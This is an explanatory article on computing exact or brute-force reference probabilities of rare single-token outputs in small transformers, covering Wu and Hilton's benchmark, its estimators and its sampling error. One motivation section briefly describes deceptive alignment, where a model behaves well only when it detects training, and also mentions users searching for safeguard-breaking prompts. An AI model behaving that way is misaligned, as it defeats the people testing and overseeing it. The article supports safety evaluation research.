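# Computing Reference Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Small Language Models by Brute Force

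## What is a rare output probability, and why would anyone need its true value?

A rare output probability is the very small probability, such as one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, that a language model produces a particular output when its input is drawn at random from a stated distribution. AI safety researchers want to estimate such probabilities with little compute, because some failures of a deployed system may be about that rare. To test an estimation method, they need cases where they already know the true probability. For very small models, they can find it by brute force, running the model on all possible inputs, or on billions of random ones, and measuring how often the output appears.

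The main published set of such answers is in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). It covers three transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. These have one, two and four layers, while large modern models can have more than a hundred.

### From a string of tokens to one output

Language models read and write text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use, 48,262 in each of these three models. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes a forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input. The model first replaces each input token with a list of 512 numbers from a table learned in training. Each layer then updates these lists. An attention block moves information between positions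 in the text, so the list at the last position comes to depend on the tokens before it, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses only the list at the last position, multiplying it by a second learned table to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

A token with a high logit is a likely continuation of the text. Chatbots usually convert the logits into probabilities and use them to draw the next token at random, which is why the same prompt can get different answers. Token i gets probability exp(y_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(y_j/T) over all tokens j, where y_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. Wu and Hilton worked at that limit, known as argmax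 decoding, where the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output.

With argmax decoding, only the choice of input is random. The probability of outputting "tree" is therefore how often, across many inputs, "tree" is the model's most likely token. This differs from the probability that the conversion formula gives "tree" after a single prompt. A model could give "tree" a 30% probability after some prompt and never output it there, because another token has 35%.

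### The definition, with an example

To define "across many inputs" precisely, we need an input distribution, which is an explicit rule that assigns a probability to every possible input. Wu and Hilton wrote eight of these, for inputs between 21 and 34 tokens long. Each rule draws the token at every position independently of the others, so the probability of a whole input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One rule produces strings of hexadecimal characters. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation. A third draws English words and punctuation marks according to their frequency in English text, ignoring grammar. We can calculate the exact probability of any input under these rules, which we can't do for real users' prompts, although few people would type such inputs.

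Write D for the input distribution, M(x) for the model's output on input x, and t for the target token, the output token of interest. The target probability is

Pr[M(x) = t] = sum over all inputs x of D(x) · 1[M(x) = t]

where D(x) is the probability of input x, and the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t on that input and 0 if it does not. In words: go through every possible input, keep those on which the logit of t is higher than the logit of every other token, and add up their probabilities. Wu and Hilton also state a more general version, in which any yes-or-no property of the output takes the place of "the output is t".

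In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton used the token "tree" as an example target. In an invented case small enough to sum by hand, each input has two tokens. The first is "the" with probability 0.9 or "a" with probability 0.1, and the second is "old" (0.90), "tall" (0.08) or "oak" (0.02). Only three output tokens ever get a high logit.

| Input | Probability of input | Logit of "man" | Logit of "tree" | Logit of "table" | Output |
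|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old | 0.810 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | man |
| the tall | 0.072 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | man |
| the oak | 0.018 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | tree |
| a old | 0.090 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | man |
| a tall | 0.008 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | tree |
| a oak | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | table |

The two inputs that lead to "tree" have a total probability of 0.018 + 0.008 = 0.026. The input "the tall" adds nothing to this total, although "tree" falls only 0.1 short of the top output there. "Table" has a probability of 0.002, all of it from one input.

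The probabilities of the three outputs add up to 1, since every input leads to exactly one of them. In the real models, the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary also add up to 1, so the average is about 2 × 10^-5. Tokens that come out often make the average for the rest even lower. A target probability under 10^-5 is therefore not unusual for these models.

### Why the true value is a definite number

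Once the model, the input distribution and the target token are fixed, the probability has a definite value, even if nobody has computed it, provided the computer rounds its arithmetic the same way each time. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives the fact that the quantity is "mathematically well-defined" as a reason to study the problem. The essay also points out that accurate estimates of this kind are at least NP-hard for functions in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

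An event such as "the model gives a harmful answer" is vaguer, so its measured frequency depends on who judges the answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) had two people label the same 1,050 answers from seven models. One marked 161 as harmful (15.3%) and the other 103 (9.8%). AI judges also disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' verdicts on the same answers and found that they were closer on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, called most of the advice unsafe. Such disagreement is a nuisance when the event is common, but it could be far larger than the frequency being measured when that frequency is one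 in a million. Mishra's two annotators differed on about 7% of the answers, and they seem unlikely to pick out the same handful from several million.

Researchers who want to estimate the probability of such events replace the vague event with a formal one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as harmful if a particular judge model gives it a score of at least 0.75 on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests a similar rule for the event "the model writes buggy code": show the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and check whether the reply ends in YES. An event defined this way has a definite probability, but that probability depends on the judge and the cut-off as well as on the model. A cut-off of 0.5 would define a different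 event, possibly with a very different frequency. Hilton treats choosing the definition as a separate problem, which would remain even if someone completely solved the estimation problem. This problem hardly arises with a single target token, since the output either is "tree" or is not.

Angell and colleagues also differ from Wu and Hilton in that they fix the prompt and let the model draw its answer at random, so their probability describes variation in the output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, work in that setting too and distinguish it from random inputs to a deterministic model. The two settings are mathematically similar because one can treat the random draws as an extra part of the input, as Hilton noted in the talk. They differ more in practice, since each sample with a fixed prompt may require generating a whole answer, while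 a single-token event requires one forward pass.

### Why rare outputs matter

Safety researchers care about such small probabilities because a deployed model receives far more inputs than a model under test, and different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of 10^-6 would occur about 2,500 times a day. The inputs can also shift after release. Some users search deliberately for prompts that break a model's safeguards, and an output that was one in a billion on the test distribution may be common on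 theirs. Wu and Hilton consider deceptive alignment a particularly hard case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only during training. They propose writing an input distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive in use, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on that distribution.

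### Why an estimator needs a reference value

A token such as "tree" is harmless, and Wu and Hilton concede that a simple filter could block any single token that caused concern, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. They chose single tokens as a stand-in because brute force can compute their true probabilities, so estimates can be checked against them.

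They allowed each estimation method 2^16 (65,536) forward passes and chose target tokens with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Plain sampling, the obvious method, runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and reports the fraction for which the model outputs the target token. This reveals little about such rare tokens, because even one with a probability of 10^-5 would appear less than once on average.

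| True probability | Expected appearances in 65,536 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 10^-6 | 0.066 | 6.3% |
| 10^-7 | 0.0066 | 0.65% |
| 10^-9 | 0.000066 | 0.0066% |

Wu and Hilton write that plain sampling would almost never give a positive estimate in this range. That is true for most of the range, but at the upper edge the chance is close to one half. Neither a zero estimate nor a positive one is much use. A count of zero fits a probability of 10^-6 about as well as one of 10^-9. A single appearance in 65,536 samples gives an estimate of about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is too high for every token in the range and about 15,000 times too high for the rarest.

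The budget of 65,536 samples is deliberately too small for plain sampling. However, one of Wu and Hilton's methods recombines n samples into n² artificial ones, which gives more than four billion, enough in theory to cover the whole range. This method is a type of activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and uses the tail to estimate the probability of the rare output. The main alternative is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweights the results to correct for the alteration.

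Both approaches can fail without any outward sign. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested their new estimator against Wu and Hilton's methods, using the same reference values. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. It treats two parts of the model's internal numbers as independent, which they may not be. If one method returns zero for a token and another returns 3 × 10^-7, a researcher cannot tell from the two answers which is closer to the true value, and testing another 65,536 random inputs would probably not settle it.

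Estimates are compared with a reference probability, usually called the ground truth in the literature, which has to come from far more computation. Hilton justifies the extra computation on the grounds that the models are tiny and the work needs doing only once, whereas an estimator has to use little compute every time. There are two brute-force ways to get the reference probability. Exhaustive enumeration runs the model on every possible input and adds up the probabilities of those that produce the target token, as in the six-row table above. Brute-force sampling runs the model on a very large number of random inputs and takes the share that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton used 2^32 inputs for each model and input distribution, but the result is still an estimate.

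## When can every possible input be run?

Exhaustive enumeration is possible when the input distribution allows few enough inputs for a computer to run them all. For the small transformers that Wu and Hilton studied, a few billion inputs is few enough. A program uses the same method as the six-row table above.

The program keeps a running total for each token in the vocabulary. It runs the model on every input x and adds the input's probability, D(x), to the total for the token the model outputs.

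One pass over all the inputs gives the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens. These should add up to 1, so checking their sum helps reveal inputs that the program skipped or ran twice. The procedure isn't random, so the result has no sampling error, only rounding error. A total of zero for a token proves that no allowed input produces it, which a zero count from random sampling can't do.

Storing the output for each input is also useful. The program can then find the probabilities under a different distribution over the same inputs by computing new values of D(x), without rerunning the model. Each output fits in two bytes because the vocabulary has fewer than 65,536 tokens, so two billion outputs take about four gigabytes.

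### Sharing work between inputs

Many inputs on the list begin the same way, and the program can process a shared beginning just once. This is possible because of causal attention, which lets each position in the text take information only from itself and earlier positions. The model's internal state at a position therefore depends only on the token there and the tokens before it (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*). For example, the inputs "the old", "the tall" and "the oak" all have the same internal state at "the". The program computes that state once, stores the parts that later positions need, and then processes each of the three second words separately.

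With v possible tokens at each of k positions, there are v^k inputs. Running each from scratch means processing k · v^k positions, while processing each shared prefix only once reduces this to v + v² + ... + v^k. For 32 positions with two possible tokens each, sharing reduces the total from 137 billion positions to 8.6 billion. For two positions and the full vocabulary, it saves only about half. The program must also compute the final logits separately for every input. Sharing can therefore make a feasible enumeration take several times less computation, but the number of inputs still grows exponentially with k.

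### How long can the inputs be?

With the full vocabulary, there are 48,262² = 2.33 billion two-token inputs, just over half as many as Wu and Hilton's 2^32 (4.29 billion) random inputs. A third token raises the count to 1.1 × 10^14, about 26,000 times 2^32. It is possible to run every input of a longer length if the distribution allows fewer tokens at each position.

| Tokens allowed at each position | Longest input that fits in 2^32 runs | Number of such inputs | Probability of one input, if all are equally likely |
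|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4.29 billion | 2.3 × 10^-10 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.29 billion | 2.3 × 10^-10 |
| 26 | 6 | 309 million | 3.2 × 10^-9 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 million | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| 48,262 | 2 | 2.33 billion | 4.3 × 10^-10 |

Only randomly drawn positions count towards these lengths. A prompt can contain any amount of fixed text without adding to the number of inputs.

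The last column shows the main drawback of short inputs. If all two-token inputs are equally likely, each has a probability of 4.3 × 10^-10, so an event with a probability of one in a billion consists of two or three inputs. An estimator tested on such an event has to find those few strings among billions. This is a legitimate but narrow test, and it has little to do with failures that many different inputs can cause. With 100 tokens and four positions, no event can be as rare as one in a billion, because a single input has a probability of 10^-8. Unequal token frequencies help somewhat. Two tokens with frequencies of 10^-6 form an input with a probability of 10^-12, so a one-in-a-billion event can consist of a thousand such inputs.

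Short inputs also allow fewer interactions between tokens, since two random tokens form only one pair. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are harder to approximate because their outputs depend on these interactions, so an estimator that does well on two-token inputs might do much worse on thirty-token ones.

### Why the published distributions are too large

Wu and Hilton's inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, so there are far too many to enumerate. The hexadecimal strings, for example, have 33 tokens. Even if the rule allowed only the 16 single characters at 32 of those positions, there would be 16^32, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible strings.

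The icl distribution probably has the fewest random positions. Its name stands for in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Each prompt has the form "A for _ R for _ C for _" and so on, with the letters spelling ARCTHEORY. A random word starting with the right letter fills each of the nine blanks, and the prompt ends with a random letter and "for". Only ten of the 29 tokens vary, but if each blank had 100 candidate words and the final letter could be any of 26, there would still be 2.6 × 10^19 possible prompts, about six billion times 2^32.

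A reduced version with eight words for each blank would have 8^9 × 26 = 3.5 billion prompts, few enough to run them all. This would give exact probabilities for prompts of realistic length with ten random positions, which seems a better test than two-token inputs. These probabilities would apply only to the reduced distribution, so they would not correct any of the published values.

### Running only the likeliest inputs

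When the full list of inputs is too long to run, the program can start with the most likely ones and stop early. The total probability of the inputs it has run that produce the target is a lower bound on the target probability. Adding the probability of every input it has not run gives an upper bound, since this assumes they would all produce the target. In the small example, the bounds on "tree" change as follows.

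| Next input | Output | Total probability of inputs not yet run | Bounds on the probability of "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old | man | 0.190 | 0 to 0.190 |
| a old | man | 0.100 | 0 to 0.100 |
| the tall | man | 0.028 | 0 to 0.028 |
| the oak | tree | 0.010 | 0.018 to 0.028 |
| a tall | tree | 0.002 | 0.026 to 0.028 |
| a oak | table | 0 | 0.026 |

These bounds are certain, unlike a confidence interval from sampling, which is sometimes wrong. The gap between them is always the total probability of the inputs not yet run. Telling a probability of 10^-6 from zero in every case requires that total to be below 10^-6. The lower bound for "Table", which has a probability of 0.002, stays at zero until the last row.

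Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, apply this approach to a model's outputs. They fix a prompt and bound the probability that the response satisfies some rule, such as containing no private information. Their program builds a tree of partial responses and repeatedly takes the most likely unresolved one. If that response is complete, the program checks it against the rule. Otherwise, it uses one forward pass to extend the response by every possible next token. They prove that no other order of exploring the tree resolves every response above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes. On models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier did with the same budget.

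Their success doesn't carry over easily to rare events with random inputs. A prompt counts as risky when the chance of a violating response exceeds a chosen threshold, and fairly wide bounds are often enough to tell whether it does. Language models also tend to favour a few continuations strongly, so a modest number of responses can cover much of the probability.

Running only the likeliest inputs works if they hold nearly all of the probability. With 32 positions and two possible tokens at each, where the common one has a probability of 99%, running every input with at most seven uncommon tokens takes 4.5 million runs. That is about a thousandth of the full list, and the inputs left out have a total probability of 8.5 × 10^-10. The distribution of English words is much less concentrated. If there are 25 positions and the most common token at each has a probability of 5%, the likeliest input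 has a probability of 3 × 10^-33, and 2^32 inputs cover at most 1.3 × 10^-23 of the total. The lower bound would still be about 0 and the upper bound about 1. To cover nearly all of the probability with 2^32 runs at this length, the most common token would need a probability of at least 41% at a typical position.

### Enumerating some positions and sampling the rest

Another compromise is to draw some of the tokens at random and run every possibility for the others. Write b for the sampled part of the input and a for the enumerated part. For each sampled b, the program computes

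h(b) = sum over all a of D(a) · 1[M(a, b) = t]

which is the exact probability of the target given b. It then averages h(b) over all the samples. When the tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's distributions, the expected value of this average is the target probability p.

The variance measures how much an estimate would differ from one repetition to the next. Plain sampling has a variance of p(1 − p) per sample, which splits into two parts:

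p(1 − p) = Var(h(b)) + E[h(b)(1 − h(b))]

where E is the average over random b. The last term comes from the random choice of a. Enumeration removes it, and since it can't be negative, the variance per sample never rises. The other term remains unless h(b) is the same for every b.

However, each sample now takes one run for every possible value of *a*, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of runs for each method. In the example with "tree", the result depends on which word the program enumerates.

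| Method | Runs per sample | Variance per sample | Variance per sample × runs per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample both words | 1 | 0.0253 | 0.0253 |
| Sample the first word, enumerate the second | 3 | 0.00032 | 0.00097 |
| Sample the second word, enumerate the first | 2 | 0.0163 | 0.0326 |

For the same number of runs, enumerating the second word reduces the variance by a factor of 26, while enumerating the first increases it by 29%. The second word largely determines whether the output is "tree", so most of the variance comes from it.

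The differences can be far larger with rare events. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when the last token is a certain word that has a frequency of one in a million. A program that samples the earlier tokens and enumerates the last one finds the exact probability from a single sample, in 48,262 runs. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to produce the target once. If the word has to come earlier in the input instead, nearly every sample gives h(b) = 0, and each sample still takes 48,262 runs instead of one. The last position is usually the natural one to enumerate because the model computes its output there, and because all the inputs for one sample then share everything before it, so the extra runs take less computation.

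Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two methods in a similar way. They draw prompts at random and compute strict bounds on the responses to each. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution are risky for every model and task they tested. The bounds for each prompt are certain, but the figure for the whole distribution has sampling error.

### Where researchers have run every input

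Running every possible input is routine for small models trained on arithmetic. In a well-known example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs, so a program can run the model on all of them almost instantly.

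In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this on a larger scale. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, then ran each model on all 64^4 = 16.8 million inputs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs and failed on about 13,000. The failure rate is an exact probability of the kind this method is meant to provide, although failures, at 0.08% of inputs, are far more common than the events in Wu and Hilton's tests.

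Gross and colleagues report that brute force was feasible for inputs of up to four numbers. There are 64^5 = 1.07 billion possible inputs of five numbers, which is below 2^32, but they would have had to run them all on each of 151 models. For inputs of five, ten and twenty numbers, they estimated the accuracy by importance sampling instead. The practical limit therefore depends on how many models and distributions need exact values, as well as on the length of the input.

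They also looked for proofs that avoid running every input. One of these shows that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on many others. This proof needs on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴ and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, which is fairly close to the true 99.92%. But it allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, almost sixty times the true one, so a reference value for rare events would need a much tighter proof.

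Other toy tasks are already too large. In one of Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of challenges to work out how small networks function, the task is to count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, drawn from an alphabet of ten. This gives 10^10 inputs, 2.3 times as many as 2^32. Swapping two symbols throughout a sequence doesn't change the correct answer, but it may change a trained model's answer, so a program can't skip the swapped versions.

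Real-valued inputs can't all be listed, but it may be possible to enumerate regions of the input space instead. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has ten parameters (the numbers set in training) and takes two inputs. It computes a linear formula within each of a few regions of the input plane, so the researchers checked the regions one by one and found an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, though, and ARC does not consider brute force viable for a model with 432 parameters.

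Researchers have run every possible token through real language models, but only at a single position. In *The N-Grammys*, Stewart, Trager and colleagues (2024) computed the next-token probabilities after every one-token input to Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, in at most a minute on one graphics processor. They wanted a quick way to guess upcoming tokens to speed up text generation, but the same table would give the exact probability of every output under any distribution of one-token inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues appended every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, to check whether two different inputs ever lead to the same internal state. This took about 2.6 million runs for Gemma. The 343 billion they report is the number of pairs of inputs they compared. They describe a search over all possible prompts as infeasible.

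Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, enumerated responses instead of prompts. They gave ten reward models, which score how much people would like a response, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. The researchers tried only one-token responses because the number of combinations grows so quickly with length. They took the idea loosely from the programmer Dawson, who tested mathematical functions on all four billion numbers in a common computer format.

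No one seems to have published reference probabilities obtained by running every two-token input through a trained language model. Enumeration is established on toy tasks and for single positions, but not on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Running every two-token input through their models would take fewer runs than they used for each distribution, and the exact answers could at least be used to test their sampling code.

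## How were the published reference probabilities produced?

Wu and Hilton used brute-force sampling, running each model on 2^32 random inputs from each input distribution. With three models and eight distributions, this took about 103 billion forward passes.

### The models

The three transformers come from TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom for studying the inner workings of language models. All three have a hidden dimension of 512, meaning they represent each position as a list of 512 numbers. They were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code.

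Hilton said in his talk that the models have roughly a million parameters, which is too low for the total. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 48,262 × 512 = 24.7 million entries, and the table that produces the logits has the same number. Hilton may have counted only the layers, since a layer of this width usually has about three million parameters.

### The input distributions

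Each distribution draws one token per position, so all its inputs have the same number of tokens. The lengths below include a special token that marks the start of the text.

| Name | Tokens per input | What the rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters, with the token frequencies of long random hexadecimal strings |
| camel | 33 | Pieces of words with a capital first letter, with their frequencies in Python code |
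| colon | 34 | Tokens from Python code, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Tokens from Python code, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words, pieces of words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Tokens made of letters and spaces, with their frequencies in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | Nine letters spelling ARCTHEORY, each followed by "for" and a random word, then a random letter and "for" |

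Inputs with the same number of tokens can have different numbers of characters. Wu's thesis includes a hex input whose 32 random tokens make 40 characters, because some tokens contain two or more characters. His example for the english distribution includes the words "invent School not found from cm an in one to shooting everyone". Parulekar and Liu list the lack of natural prompts, in which each word depends on the others, as one of the benchmark's limits.

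The tokens are drawn independently to suit the estimation methods. According to the Alignment Research Center, one of the two importance samplers is defined only for independent tokens, and independence makes the other much easier to program. Brute-force sampling works for any distribution that a computer can draw from, such as passages written by another language model, an extension that the Center suggests for future work. The same counting procedure would produce reference probabilities for these inputs, but it would also require generating several billion passages.

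Wu and Hilton used the first four distributions in the table while developing their methods and kept the last four for a final test, to avoid tailoring the methods to the test distributions. They used the same sampling procedure to get reference values for all eight.

### From random inputs to counts

For one model and one distribution, the procedure starts with a counter at zero for every token in the vocabulary. It then repeats three steps 4,294,967,296 times:

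1. Draw a random token for each position, following the rule for that distribution.
2. Run the model on the resulting input and find the token with the highest logit.
3. Add one to that token's counter.

Each token's final count divided by 2^32 is its reference probability. In practice, a graphics processor handles many inputs at once, but this doesn't change the counts.

The procedure never calculates the probability of an input, because random sampling already draws likely inputs more often. Exhaustive enumeration visits every input once, so it has to weight each one by its probability. In the earlier example with six possible inputs, "tree" had a probability of 0.026, so a thousand random inputs would produce it 26 times on average, though one batch might give 22 and another 31.

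As with exhaustive enumeration, a single set of runs gives a value for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens not chosen as targets beforehand. An importance sampler has to start again for each target, so at 2^16 forward passes per target, it uses 2^24 (16.8 million) for 256 targets. The reference run uses 65,536 times as many passes as the estimate for one target, but only 256 times as many as the estimates for all of them.

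Most of those passes still produce tokens that aren't benchmark targets. No target has a measured probability above 10^-5, so 256 targets together account for at most 0.26% of the inputs. The remaining inputs only help establish how rare the targets are.

Only the output at the last position of each input can be counted. The model could compute logits at every position, which would give 33 outputs for a 33-token input, but the output after the first twenty tokens is the model's output for a twenty-token input, which belongs to a different distribution. The difference would be especially large for colon, because only the complete input is certain to end with a colon.

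The counters also take up less than half a megabyte of memory, at eight bytes each. They don't record which inputs led to which output, so someone who wanted to see the few inputs behind a very rare token would have to save them during the run or repeat the run with the same sequence of random numbers.

In his talk, Hilton spoke of "a billion samples" for the ground truth, but the paper and Wu's thesis give the figure as 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. He was probably rounding, as he did when he described the estimators' budget of 65,536 forward passes as roughly 100,000. The difference matters for the rarest targets. In one billion runs, a token with a probability of 10^-9 would appear once on average, which is too rarely to give a reliable reference value. In 2^32 runs it appears 4.3 times on average, which still leaves a relative standard error of about 48%.

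### Which tokens became targets

For each pair of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

The window's limits of 10^-5 and 10^-9 correspond to about 42,950 and 4.3 hits. Hits are whole numbers, so a token needs at least five to enter the window. Four hits give a measured probability of 9.3 × 10^-10, which is too low. Five give 1.16 × 10^-9, the smallest possible reference value, and six give 1.40 × 10^-9. The reference values for the rarest targets therefore come in steps of up to 20%. Near the top of the window, one hit changes the value by only about 0.002%.

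The window applies to the measured probability, since that is the only one available. By chance, a token whose true probability is slightly below 10^-9 can get a fifth hit and be included, while one slightly above can get too few hits and be excluded.

In an appendix, Wu and Hilton rank the tokens from most to least frequent for each model and distribution, and plot measured probability against rank. The number of candidate targets is the number of ranks between the points where a curve passes 10^-5 and 10^-9. Tokens with one to four hits rank after the candidates because their measured probabilities are below 10^-9. The lowest value a curve can reach is 2.3 × 10^-10, which corresponds to a single hit. The curves leave out tokens that never appeared, whether they were impossible or just too rare.

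Of the 24 pairs, 22 had more than the 256 candidates needed. The exceptions were the hex inputs, for which the two-layer model had only 159 tokens in the window and the four-layer model 135. A likely reason is that these models tend to continue a long string of hexadecimal characters with more of the same, so few other tokens ever get the highest logit. For these two pairs, every token in the window became a target, without random selection. The full benchmark thus has 5,926 targets instead of 6,144 (24 sets of 256). The same token can be a target in several pairs, with a different reference probability in each.

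Wu and Hilton also used the counts to choose tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, and tuned their methods' settings on those tokens. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own method on 100 random tokens from the same range. They point out that plain sampling can measure these probabilities with a modest number of samples, so tuning doesn't require knowing the probabilities of much rarer tokens. In a million random inputs, a token at the lower end of the range would appear about ten times, and one at the upper end about a thousand times.

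### How rare the targets are

The targets are spread unevenly over the four powers of ten in the window, with more at the rare end, because the random choice gave every token in the window the same chance and the window contains more very rare tokens than moderately rare ones. Parulekar and Liu give the number of targets by hit count for each model. The totals below combine the three models.

| Hits in 2^32 runs | Measured probability | Targets | Share of all targets | Targets per tenfold range |
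|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1.2 × 10^-9 to 4.4 × 10^-9 | 1,310 | 22% | 2,180 |
| 20 to 49 | 4.7 × 10^-9 to 1.1 × 10^-8 | 718 | 12% | 1,800 |
| 50 to 199 | 1.2 × 10^-8 to 4.6 × 10^-8 | 977 | 16% | 1,620 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 4.7 × 10^-8 to 4.7 × 10^-7 | 1,382 | 23% | 1,380 |
| 2,000 or more | 4.7 × 10^-7 to 10^-5 | 1,539 | 26% | 1,160 |

The last column adjusts for the different widths of the bands. It falls steadily, with targets almost twice as dense at the rare end as at the common end. Just over half of the targets appeared fewer than 200 times in 4.3 billion runs, and more than a fifth appeared fewer than 20 times. Any score that gives each target equal weight therefore depends a good deal on reference values with small counts.

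Wu and Hilton could instead have drawn the same number of targets from each power of ten, which would have put fewer of them near the lower limit. The method they chose is simple, and its targets are representative of the tokens in the window.

### Reuse of the values

Parulekar and Liu reused the models, distributions and reference probabilities in their July 2026 paper. They describe drawing 256 random tokens from the window for each pair, so some of their targets may differ from Wu and Hilton's. The targets for hex with the two larger models must be identical, because there were no others to choose from. The totals in their breakdown for those models fall short of 2,048 by exactly the missing 97 and 121.

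They also recovered the hit count from each reference probability, which anyone with the values can do by multiplying by 2^32. This returns the original whole number because dividing a count of this size by a power of two is exact in binary arithmetic. The count shows how precise the probability is. A probability of 2 × 10^-9 comes from about nine hits and one of 2 × 10^-6 from about 8,600, so the first has a much larger relative error.

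Parulekar and Liu reused the code that Wu and Hilton released and found a mistake in one routine of the recombination method. The routine was supposed to allow tiny violations of a constraint, but it applied the tolerance in the wrong direction and treated some valid solutions as violations. The method did better once they corrected this. The mistake affected only that estimator, not the reference probabilities, which come from plain counting.

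Both papers use the same counts, so they share the same sampling error. If a token got eight hits when five were expected, its reference value is too high in both papers, and their agreement is not evidence that the value is right. A second, independent sample of 2^32 inputs would provide a check, but neither paper reports one.

Researchers studying the same models and input distributions could use the existing counts without running the models again. They could pick tokens from the window other than the published targets, or raise the window's lower limit to 10^-8, where a token has about 43 hits. A new model or input distribution would need its own sampling run.

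## How large is the sampling error that remains?

A second run with 2^32 new random inputs would give different hit counts, and therefore different reference probabilities. The typical error is about 0.5% of the true value for the most common targets in the benchmark and about 50% for the rarest. Wu and Hilton don't give error bars for their reference values, but anyone can calculate them from the hit counts.

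### The error formula

Take a token with true probability p, and run the model on N random inputs. Each input produces the token with probability p, independently of the others, so the hit count K follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[K = k] = C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N inputs are hits. The count has a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p). The estimate K/N therefore has a mean of p, so it is right on average, and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

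√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The approximation drops the factor 1 − p, which is at least 0.99999 when p is 10^-5 or less. The error then depends only on Np, the expected number of hits, and not on the size of the model or the length of the inputs.

Parulekar and Liu give this formula in an appendix and list errors of 48%, 15% and 4.8% for probabilities of 10^-9, 10^-8 and 10^-7. The same formula gives the other figures below.

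| True probability | Expected hits in 2^32 runs | Standard deviation in hits | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 42,950 | 207 | 0.48% |
| 10^-6 | 4,295 | 66 | 1.5% |
| 10^-7 | 429 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 10^-8 | 43 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 10^-9 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 48% |

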